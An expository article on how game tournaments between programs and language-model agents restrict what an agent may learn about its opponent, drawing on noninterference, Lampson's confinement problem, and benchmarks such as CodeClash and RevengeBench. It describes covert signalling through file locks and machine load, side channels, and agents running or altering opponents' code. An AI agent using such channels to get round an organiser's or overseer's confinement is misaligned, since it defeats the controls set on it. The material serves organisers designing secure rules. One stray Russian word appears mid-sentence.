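# Information restrictions in games between agents: what an agent may learn about its opponent, and how side channels undermine the rules

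## Games, observations and side channels

An information restriction is a rule that limits what a player may learn about its opponent during a game. In many card games, for example, players may not see each other's hands. When the players are agents, meaning programs or AI systems that choose moves, software has to implement the restriction. The organiser writes an engine, which runs the game, holds its full state and calls the agents. At each turn the engine gives the agent an observation, which contains what the rules let that agent see. Anything else that the engine or the opponent holds is hidden state.

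Most information restrictions let each agent see only the past moves. This rule is easy to state but hard to enforce, because an agent is also a program running on a machine, often the same machine as its opponent. It can get information through the clock, the memory or the file system, which the organiser did not think of as part of the game. Two very simple games show the difficulty, and programmers have held tournaments in both.

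### Two games

In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose simultaneously. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner scores +1, the loser −1, and a tie gives both 0. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time averages zero against every opponent in the long run, so to finish ahead, an agent has to predict what its opponent will do. *Roshambo*, a reference page of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), records two programming competitions in the game that Darse Billings organised in September 1999 and July 2000.

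*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes a rock-paper-scissors competition between programs. A match ran for 1,000 rounds, and each program saw all the moves so far but nothing else that would identify its opponent. The moves alone were enough to exploit opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues replayed 43 of the bots against one another, Greenberg, the winner in 2000, averaged 288 points a match. They also trained a neural network to predict each bot's next move from the last twenty rounds. For the bots that competitors had submitted, it was right between 48% and 94% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

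The prisoner's dilemma is the other game. Each player either cooperates or defects, again at the same moment, and the payoffs (agent first, opponent second) are these:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection scores more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would have got 3. When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game, and Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the 63 surviving Fortran programs from the second tournament running again. On every turn, each program received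 six numbers: the opponent's last move, the turn number, the two running scores, a random number, and its own last move. This is a complete interface, meaning the declared set of inputs and calls through which an agent receives observations and returns moves. Few later tournaments have an interface that is so easy to write down.

Recent experiments with language models keep the same payoff table but change what a player can know about its opponent. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an agent sees up to twenty past moves and the probability that the match will end after any given round. In *Skill Issue* (2026), the players exchange free-form messages before each of ten decisions.

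### What there is to learn about an opponent

Past moves are the least controversial information to give an agent, and they are normally public in both games. The opponent's identity is more sensitive. Billings withheld it, but a program may still recognise an opponent from its style of play, and his rules did not forbid this.

Neither game has hidden cards or positions. Hidden information is central to poker, and *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) presents a chess variant without captures in which players compete only to locate the enemy king. Each turn, a player spreads probability over the board and scores the share placed on the king's actual square. If the king is within sight of the player's pieces, the engine shows its square. If not, the player learns only that the king is out of view.

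An agent could also learn its opponent's source code, which some organisers deliberately provide (a rule known as source visibility), or its opponent's next move. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that knew each move in advance would win all 1,000 rounds, even against an opponent choosing at random, against which legitimate study gives no advantage.

An agent can sometimes work out one of these items from another. The old competition bots are now openly available, so an agent that knew it was facing Greenberg could in principle consult Greenberg's code. If a program does not randomise, an agent can work out its next move from its code and the past moves. An organiser who withholds one item but lets agents learn another may therefore be withholding very little.

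### The restriction as a formula

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) provides a suitable model. The game starts in a world state *w*, the players act, and the state changes to *w′*. An observation function then determines what each player observes. Each observation has a private part, which only that player receives, and a public part, which everyone receives. In poker, the private part contains the player's own cards, and the public part contains the board cards and the betting (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, there is nothing to observe. Agent *i*'s history, *hᵢ*, is the sequence of observations it has received and actions it has taken. A strategy maps each history to probabilities over actions.

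The restriction then takes one line. A compliant agent's move is

*aᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ, rᵢ)*

where *rᵢ* is the agent's own randomness, drawn independently of the hidden state. In the model this holds by definition, since a map that also looked at *w* would not count as a strategy. A real agent is a program with whatever inputs the machine happens to give it, and there the formula becomes something the organiser has to bring about.

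Axelrod's second tournament shows how easily an information restriction can fail. He did not tell entrants how long the matches would be, because an agent that knows which round is the last can defect in it without fear of reprisal. But he drew five lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair of entries. An entry that could remember its earlier matches could therefore have worked out the lengths, even though its six inputs did not reveal them. Knight and colleagues found that the runner-up, written by Danny Champion, never reset one of its variables, whose value could therefore carry over from one match to the next. This looks like an ordinary slip, and it would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match in isolation. His final tournament code is lost, so nobody can check. If the matches did share memory, the program's moves depended on something outside *hᵢ* and *rᵢ*, probably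 without Champion's knowledge.

### Noninterference

Computer security has its own version of the requirement. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a machine with many users and asked when one group of them, *G*, leaves another user *u* untouched. Take any sequence *c* of commands that the users might issue, and let purge(*c*) be the same sequence with every command from *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every *c*,

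seen(*u*, *c*) = seen(*u*, purge(*c*))

so that *u* sees the same output whether or not *G* did anything. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes this as an experiment: the user issues a command, reads the result and tries to tell whether the other group has been active. Information has flowed if some experiment of this kind succeeds.

The definition of noninterference is too strict to apply unchanged to a game, because an opponent's moves are supposed to reach the agent. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* proves that, for parties that randomise, noninterference is equivalent to one party obtaining no evidence about the protocol the other follows, yet skill in rock-paper-scissors consists of gathering such evidence. Rushby was concerned with systems in which information may pass only by an approved path. In an encryption controller,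 for example, the plaintext side may reach the network only through the encryption device and a bypass for message headers. Similarly, the opponent and the engine in a game may influence the agent only through the observation.

The version for games accordingly holds the observations fixed. Let *x* and *x′* be two possible contents of the hidden state, both consistent with the same history *h*. For every move *a*,

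Pr(*aᵢ* = *a* | *h*, *x*) = Pr(*aᵢ* = *a* | *h*, *x′*)

The condition means that changing the hidden information must not change the agent's behavior if its observations stay the same. Suppose a poker opponent holds an ace in one deal and a seven in another, and bets identically in both. If the agent's own cards and the board are also the same, it must call and fold with the same probabilities in both deals. If the ace leads the opponent to bet more, the agent may react, because the bet is part of its history. A compliant agent satisfies the condition automatically, because *x* does not appear in its formula.

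Goguen and Meseguer note that their approach does not cover a user who infers something secret from information the user was entitled to have, which in a game is good play. It also does not cover information that users obtain outside the modelled system, a serious omission for a tournament organiser. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists among the paper's implicit assumptions that outputs are the only way to get information. If a model leaves out the processor's load, for example, a proof based on that model does not protect against an agent that measures the load.

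### Confinement and unintended channels

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had started from the routes that such models omit. A customer runs a service written by somebody else on private data, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Blocking access to the customer's other files does not help, since the service needs the private data to do its job. Lampson noted that the service could write the data to a file that its owner reads later, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary its load on the machine while another program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called channels of this last kind, those "not intended for information transfer at all", covert.

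Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a message. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and argued that a trustworthy supervisor (the part of the operating system that runs the other programs) was possible. But he conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In a tournament the engine does the supervisor's job, so its author is also unlikely to have a rigorous way to find every channel.

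One of Lampson's examples relies on a rule in many systems that a program cannot open a file while another program is writing it. The sender either opens a file for writing or leaves it closed. The receiver then tries to open the same file and learns one bit from whether the attempt succeeds. Two more files act as clocks, which the sender and receiver use to signal when they are ready. By repeating these steps, the sender can transmit a message of any length without putting any of it in a file's contents.

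That procedure is covert signalling, in which two willing parties deliberately communicate over a route that was not meant for messages. A side channel reveals information without anyone having to send it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) models a side channel as an output that depends on some sensitive input. Its example is an eavesdropper on SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, who tries to guess a password that the person typing it does not want to share. The same physical route can be used for signalling or act as a side channel, but the players' incentive to signal depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, one player's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by informing the other and the organiser mainly has side channels to fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that can reassure each other may collect 3 points a round instead of 1. *Skill Issue*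 openly permits such reassurance, so it breaks no rule there.

### How much a signal gives away

Whether a stray signal tells an agent anything is a question with a numerical answer. Let *X* be the hidden fact and *Y* the signal. Their mutual information, as *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) defines it, is the uncertainty about *X* before seeing *Y* minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

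*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. It is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent and positive otherwise. *Microwalk-CI* (2022), which deals with side channels in JavaScript programs, uses the same quantity, with a secret as *X* and what an attacker can observe as *Y*.

For games the comparison has to start from what the agent already knows legitimately. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) gives the conditional form, which measures the dependence between *X* and *Y* that is left once a third variable is known. With the permitted history *H* in that role, a side channel is a signal from outside the declared observation for which

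*I*(*X*; *Y* | *H*) > 0

A signal scores zero if it only repeats past moves or is a random number unrelated to the opponent.

Consider the smallest possible case. The engine tosses a fair coin and hides it, and the agent calls heads or tails, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. With nothing to go on it wins half the time. Now suppose that some quirk of the machine produces a signal that matches the coin three times in four. The signal and the coin agree on heads with probability 3/8 and on tails with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. Putting these into the formula gives

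0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.439 − 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

That is less than a fifth of the one bit needed to know the coin for certain. Yet an agent that follows the signal wins 75% of its calls, which raises its average score from zero to half a point a round, or 500 points over 1,000 rounds. Greenberg averaged 288 at the same stakes in a harder game.

The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. Mutual information is an average suited to many uses of a channel, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains, and it is a poor measure when an adversary sees one output and acts on it. For two programs that want to exchange messages through the faulty signal, 0.19 bits is the right figure, since they would need more than five signals to send each bit reliably. The guesser does not need reliable bits and gains from any signal that makes its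 guesses right more often.

*Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) sets out a measure for that situation, which compares the chance of guessing the secret in one attempt before and after the signal arrives. Here the chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, called min-entropy leakage, is about 0.58 bits. This measure can also miss a leak. If the coin came up heads nine times in ten, the same three-in-four signal would never be strong enough to justify calling tails. The win rate would stay at 90% and min-entropy leakage would be zero, although mutual information would still be about 0.07 bits. An organiser should therefore use mutual information to check whether a channel exists, and the win rate to see how it affected the results.

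## Choosing how much an agent may learn about its opponent

Before writing rules about forbidden information, an organiser has to decide what to show each agent besides its opponent's moves. Giving agents more access changes the skill the tournament measures and usually leaves the organiser with less to keep secret.

Timing also matters when the entries are programs. An author, now often a language model, writes the program before the match, and the program then plays alone. The author may study an opponent's old games even if the program sees only the current moves. In most of the experiments below, the author received the extra information. Programs that read each other's code during play are a separate case with their own theory.

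### Five levels of access

The main options, from least to most access, are these:

| Level | What the agent or its author receives | Skill it mainly tests | What the organiser must still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | Moves of the current match, from an unnamed opponent | Playing against strangers | Names, earlier matches, code |
| Identity and memory | The opponent's name, and whatever the agent kept from earlier matches | Learning a particular rival's habits | Other players' matches, code |
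| Full logs | Detailed records of earlier games | Analysing a lot of data | Code, and any hidden state in the logs |
| Previous code | The program the opponent used last time | Reading code and guessing how it will change | The current version |
| Current code | The program the opponent is about to use | Finding a direct counter | Hidden state and random numbers |

The moves-only level puts newcomers and veterans in the same position, because nobody gains by researching a known rival. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) applied this restriction about as strictly as possible. It generated new two-player betting games by computer and had twelve language models play more than 40,000 matches. Each match was a single deal between models that did not know whom they faced and remembered no earlier deal. A model could react only to the few actions its opponent took within that deal,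 so the results mostly measure planning under uncertainty. Reasoning about the opponent did not yet help, which is unsurprising given how little evidence a single deal provides about the opponent.

In a longer match, the same restriction tests whether an agent can work out its opponent's strategy. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had language models play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The simpler bots picked each move by a fixed rule based on the last few moves, and followed the rule 90% of the time. Random play earns an average of about 0.67 points a round, while an agent that has worked out the rule averages at least 2.6. Using only the moves and results, the strongest models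 won more often than the people did and could beat more complex bots.

An organiser can apply the same restriction to a program's author. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives a language model the rules of a game and the formats for observations and moves. The model writes a program and repairs it using the error messages from failed tests, but learns nothing about its rivals before the tournament. This restriction suits an organiser who wants to compare general programming ability, since a program tuned to beat one rival may do badly against the others.

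The drawback of the moves-only level is that the organiser has the most to hide. Names must not leak, and agents must carry nothing from one match to the next. Memory between matches would be a particular problem in *GENSTRAT*. Shadarevian and colleagues ran each deal twice with the models in swapped seats, and reused the random seed (the number from which the computer generates the deal) so that each seat offered the same conditions both times. A model that remembered the first deal could probably work out its opponent's cards in the second.

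If agents know whom they face and remember earlier matches, the tournament looks more like business or diplomacy, where the same parties meet repeatedly. The organiser no longer has to erase anything between matches. But the names have to be reliable, because otherwise an entry could pose as another and benefit from that entry's reputation.

Full logs add far more detail and may include games the agent did not play in. An agent can study them to prepare for an opponent, much as sports teams study recordings. A log designed for debugging may include hidden cards or the random seed, so the organiser has to remove whatever the players should not know.

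Code reveals more than any log because it also shows what the opponent would do in situations that have never come up. Giving agents access to it is realistic only where developers publish their software. If each author may read the other's current code and then revise their own, neither version is ever final. The organiser can avoid this by sharing the previous round's code instead, and then has to guard only the current version. If the organiser also shares the current version and freezes both programs, the only secrets left are the hidden state of the game and any random numbers the programs will draw.

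### The previous code in CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) compares two of these levels. In this benchmark, language models write programs that compete at games such as poker, BattleSnake (snakes trying to survive on a grid) and Halite (a contest for territory and resources). A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its program, and the programs then play each other, normally 1,000 times. Each model then receives the full logs. The only other information it keeps from earlier rounds is what it wrote in its own files.

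By default, neither model can see the other's code. Yang and colleagues chose this because human developers work independently and can keep their code private. They add that open code would bring the contest closer to a game of perfect information, such as chess. The comparison is inexact, because a poker player who has read the opponent's program still does not know the opponent's cards.

The default already offers a lot of information, but the models made poor use of it. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the models' work and checked its verdicts against human ratings of 100 sessions. Many models only read the first lines of a log or calculated the last round's win rate. For each model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds included edits that nothing it had looked at could justify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better but still gave unsupported explanations for losses in more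 than 17% of rounds, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds.

The models also recovered badly from defeats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of rounds after a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt. Some of the drop would occur even if the model adapted, because it loses more often to strong opponents and faces the same opponent again in the next round.

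For the visible-code variant, Yang and colleagues took three models and ran ten tournaments for each pair. Before editing, each model received a read-only copy of the program its opponent had used in the previous round. Subtracting the reported changes from the new win rates gives the rates with code hidden:

| Model | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible | Change in points | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
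|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | −1.8 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | −5.5 | 52.9% |

The paper contradicts itself about which game this was. The main text names Core War, in which small assembly programs fight for control of a shared memory, and the appendix names Halite. The ratings from the main experiment suggest it was Halite. GPT-5 led the three models with code hidden, and Yang and colleagues report that opening the code did not change the order. In the main experiment, GPT-5 was 114 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Halite but 442 points behind it in Core War, a gap at which the rating formula predicts that Sonnet would win about 93% of their tournaments.

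In either game, the win rates cannot show how much access to an opponent's code helps, because both sides had it. Every win for one model is a loss for another, so the changes in the three models' win rates would nearly cancel whether reading the code helped all of them write better programs or helped none of them.

The changes may also be due to chance. Each model played 300 rounds in this variant, but the rounds aren't independent, since programs carry over from one round to the next and one side often dominates a whole tournament. GPT-5's win rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 points if the rounds were independent. If each of its 20 tournaments counts as a single observation, the standard error is nearly 10 points, which is larger than any change in the table.

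Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected its opponent's code in practically every round and gained nothing measurable, while GPT-5 rarely looked and did better. Yang and colleagues conclude that frequent inspection does not necessarily bring an advantage. One reason may be that the copy was a round old, which would have made it least reliable in the early rounds, when the models changed their playing code most. GPT-5 may also have already learned enough from the logs, but the experiment could not test that.

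### Recovering a strategy from recorded games

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) measured in *RevengeBench* how much of a program's strategy can be learned from its games. They took 75 programs that language models had written for *CodeClash*, 15 from each of five games, and hid the code. They left out Core War because its actions do not allow the necessary comparison. Twelve language models then tried to write programs that behaved like the hidden ones.

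A model had five rounds for each target. In each round, it received records of the target's games against 20 other programs and a list of positions where its latest attempt would have acted differently from the target. In the active version of the test, but not the passive one, it could also write up to five opponents per round, called probes, to elicit revealing behavior from the target.

The score starts from a distance between two actions in the same position, which runs from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different ones. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. Poker is more forgiving: betting 90 chips where the target bets 100 costs little, but folding there costs the full 1. Averaging over positions from games that the model has not seen gives the distance *D* between two programs. If *D*₀ is the distance of the simple program that every model starts with, and *D*_min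 is the lowest distance that the model reaches in any round, then

recovery = 1 − *D*_min / *D*₀

Suppose that the starting program for BattleSnake disagrees with the target in 60 of 100 positions, and that the model's five versions disagree in 45, 30, 21, 27 and 24. The lowest distance is 0.21, so recovery is 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The best version chooses the target's move 79% of the time, so a recovery of 65% can mean a fairly good copy. The two later versions were worse, but they don't lower the score because only the best version counts. This rule raises every model's результат, since each model's last version was worse than an earlier one for between 16% and 55% of targets.

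In a deliberately basic setup where models worked only through a command line, average recovery ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83% using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a high reasoning setting. Better tools and more reasoning each contributed to that result, so an organiser cannot treat the rate from one setup as an upper limit for entrants using another.

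GPT-5 had been one of the models that made little use of the logs in *CodeClash*. In *RevengeBench*, however, its whole job was to reproduce the opponent, and it received a list of its mistakes. The information was therefore available to a model that looked for it, and an organiser should judge a log by what a determined reader could extract from it.

Probing added surprisingly little. The following table gives the average distance from the target, so lower is better:

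| Model | Watching only | Watching and probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Probes helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but usually only a little, and how much they helped depended heavily on their design. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that survived for a long time and so led the target into more varied positions, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing. The passive results matter more for an organiser. A rule against probing would be hard to apply, because a probe is just an odd way of playing, and an author who obeyed the rule would still learn most of what there was to learn.

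Other partial restrictions had mixed effects. Rahmani and colleagues cleared the models' conversation history after each round, and recovery fell by one to five points, with GPT-5 dropping from 71.9% to 67.2%. The models could still keep notes in files, so clearing an agent's history achieves little if it keeps its files. In another test, the models received written summaries of the target's behavior instead of the raw records. GPT-5 did almost as well, with an average distance of 0.17, but GPT-5.4-mini fell back to 0.35. A language model looking for decision rules wrote the summaries, so an organiser's match reports would probably reveal less.

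Rahmani and colleagues also found practically no relationship between a target program's strength and how hard it was to copy, although all the targets came from the stronger part of the pool. Some comparisons between individual targets are unreliable. When Gemma 4 31B repeated the test five times, it found much the same targets hard in poker and BattleSnake, but in the other three games the results for individual targets varied a lot from run to run. The averages over all 75 targets are more dependable.

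The records may also have been more detailed than what a player would see at the table. Rahmani and colleagues define them as containing both the target's action and the state in which it acted. In poker, that state would seem to include the target's own cards, which an opponent normally sees only if the hand goes to a showdown. Poker was the easiest game to recover, but it would presumably have been harder if the logs had left out those cards.

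### What the information is worth in play

An accurate copy of an opponent's code may not help a player win, so Rahmani and colleagues tested this by having five language models write programs to beat 20 of the targets, five from each of four games. In the blind condition, the models knew only the rules and the results of their own games. In a second condition they also received the code recovered in the earlier experiment, and in a third they received the target's true code instead. Each tournament had five rounds of 30 games, and the target never changed. Unlike in *CodeClash*, only one side received information, so an increase in win rate directly measures the value of that information.

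The main text reports 540 tournaments and about 81,000 games, figures that are consistent at 150 games per tournament, but an appendix reports 720 tournaments. Running all five models under every condition with the paper's three repetitions would have taken 900 tournaments, so it is uncertain how many each average includes.

All five models won least often when blind, more often with the recovered code, and most often with the true code. The recovered code was therefore useful even though it was an imperfect copy.

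The weaker models gained most from seeing their opponent's true code. For GPT-5 and a smaller model from the same family, the code gave a large advantage at first, but this shrank towards zero over the five rounds as the programs they wrote without it improved. For DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, the advantage lasted to the end because they barely improved without the code. Access to code thus narrowed the gap between strong and weak models, so an organiser who wants to measure how well models learn from play has a reason to withhold it.

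Rahmani and colleagues support this pattern with a negative correlation between a model's blind win rate against a target and its gain from information. Some of that correlation arises because the gain is the informed win rate minus the blind one, so a blind attempt that happens to go badly makes the gain look larger. A model that already wins nearly every game also has little room to improve. The round-by-round results are better evidence because they show which models caught up without help.

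Two design choices affect the size of the gains. The experiment used the targets that the models had recovered best, so a typical recovered program would probably help less. The instructions also told the models to write a robust program first and then use the opponent's code to refine it. An author who cared only about beating that one opponent might have gained more from the true code.

*GENSTRAT* included a similar comparison in its betting games. Shadarevian and colleagues had language models play against fixed programs, sometimes showing the models the program's strategy and sometimes hiding it. The models did about 0.7 chips a game better when they saw the strategy. The gap between the best and worst of the twelve models in the main tournament was much larger, at about three chips a game.

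### What hiding the code still protects

Hiding a program's code does not hide its strategy if opponents can study enough of its games. The moves have to be visible for the game to work, and they reveal much of what the organiser meant to withhold. Keeping the code secret can still be worthwhile, because it keeps the contest closer to ordinary commercial competition and makes authors work for what they learn. But if somebody alleges a breach, an author's accurate model of a rival's program does not prove that the author saw the code.

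Code also contains things that games may never reveal. Suppose a program plays normally except after one rare sequence of moves, which comes up in 1% of positions. A copy that is perfect apart from missing this exception has a distance of at most 0.01 and a recovery score close to 100%. That score is badly misleading if the exception decides important games. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare positions can matter out of proportion to their number. They also note that different programs can behave almost identically over a limited number of games, in which case no amount of skill will identify the original.

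The targets in *RevengeBench* were also unusually easy to study because they were fixed programs that did not adapt between games, conceal their strategy or react to probes. A real entrant could randomise more, save its best ideas for important matches, or behave differently when an opponent's play looked like an experiment. In *CodeClash*, the opponent's program could change every round, so even a perfect copy would go out of date. The recovery rates therefore do not carry over directly to opponents who know they are being studied.

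An organiser who wants strategies to stay private has to limit what opponents can observe as well as what they can read. Shorter matches, anonymous opponents and less detailed logs all help, and the single deals in *GENSTRAT* leave almost nothing to copy. But such a tournament can no longer measure how well an agent learns about its opponent.

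## Letting agents read or run each other's code

Giving every program its opponent's current code settles who may see what, but the organiser still has to police what programs do with that code. A program can run its opponent's code, feed it false information or, if the software is carelessly written, change it. Players in open-code tournaments have tried all three.

The main argument for openness is that open programs can reach agreements that closed ones cannot. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is worthless because the player who makes it still gains by defecting. If the promise is part of a program's code, the opponent can check it before moving. In episode *49* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a charity that could publish the code of the AI system managing its donations. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating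 LLMs in Open-Source Games*, add that regulators and security teams can inspect a submitted program, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then returns a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

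The standard example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, so its author writes it as a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code. Two CliqueBots earn 3 points each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching and cooperation is stable even in a single-round game.

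Tennenholtz proved more generally that a program equilibrium can produce any pair of average scores that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least its minimax score. A player's minimax score is the lowest score its opponent can hold it to when it responds as well as possible, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this result.

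Open code can enforce agreements that are unfair to one player, so some of these equilibria are lopsided. Suppose the agreed programs have the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time. The first player then averages 1.5 points and the second 4. The first player would prefer an even split, but if it departs from the agreed program, the second player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1 point.

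CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. An extra space is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which has no effect on what a program does. The same happens if one author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in mathematical logic notation, so even the two inventors' programs would have defected against each other. An author can add a list of other acceptable programs, but has to know about each of them in advance.

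### Predicting behavior instead of matching text

A more flexible program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious method is to run that code. Suppose program A runs program B to find out what B would do against A, then copies the answer, and B does the same with A. When A runs B, B starts a new copy of A, which starts a new copy of B, and so on without end. Each copy waits for an answer from the next, so none of them ever returns a move, however fast the computer is.

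LaVictoire and colleagues, who include Mihály Bárász, avoid the problem by replacing simulation with proof. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It is not obvious what happens when FairBot meets itself, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let *φ* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □*φ* mean that a proof of *φ* exists. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds such a proof, so its code guarantees that

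□*φ* → *φ*

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, applies here. If a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove □*φ* → *φ*, it can also prove *φ*. So a proof that FairBot cooperates exists, FairBot finds it, and both copies cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Their programs guarantee □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each half, so

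□(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*)

and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. The authors could even have used different programming languages.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming that arithmetic proves nothing false. But it does cooperate with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 2 more points. LaVictoire and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass this test, but CooperateBot fails it. PrudentBot has to look for this second proof in a slightly stronger formal system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

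These results assume unlimited computing power. A practical FairBot would have to stop searching at some maximum proof length, and would defect against a cooperative opponent if the shortest proof of the opponent's cooperation were longer than that. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of some opponents, such as large neural networks.

### Simulation with a way to stop

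In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld returned to simulation and kept the chain of simulations from running forever. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, one of the simulated copies eventually cooperates without running anything. The copy that was waiting for it then cooperates too, and so on back up to the real program. Oesterheld compares this to Tit for Tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move.

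The expected length of the chain is easy to calculate. The first program always runs. With probability 1 − *ε* it starts another, which faces the same odds. If *E* is the expected number of programs, then

*E* = 1 + (1 − *ε*)*E*, so *E* = 1/*ε*

At *ε* = 0.05 the average chain contains 20 programs, counting the real one. The opponent's real program starts a chain of its own, so a match takes about 40 runs on average. The probability that a chain exceeds *n* programs is 0.95 to the power *n*, so about 1 in 100 is longer than 90. A time limit well above what the average match needs could therefore still stop some honest entries. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long run times as a weakness of the method.

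Against DefectBot, the program cooperates in 5% of games and gets nothing for it. Lowering *ε* to 0.01 would reduce that to 1%, but the average chain would grow to 100 programs.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that this program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that neither player gains by switching programs. Two programmers can therefore choose different methods without consulting each other and their programs will still cooperate, which was impossible with CliqueBot.

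With three players, the method fails because each program has two opponents to simulate. Each simulation then starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows instead of falling to zero. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the organiser give all programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program reads from the sequence how many earlier steps to simulate, then passes the simulated programs a shortened sequence, which makes them simulate fewer steps. Because a simulated program has no information about how many steps come after its own, it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

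These programs can use the shared sequence to reach any of Tennenholtz's outcomes in which every player gets more than its minimax score. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can reach all of these outcomes without it. The organiser must therefore supply the sequence as an extra input. The rules must also let a program give its simulated opponent altered random numbers, which some organisers might regard as tampering.

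### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

Alex Mennen ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma on the discussion site LessWrong in 2013. Competitors wrote functions in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Mennen banned input and output of any kind and allowed one entry per person.

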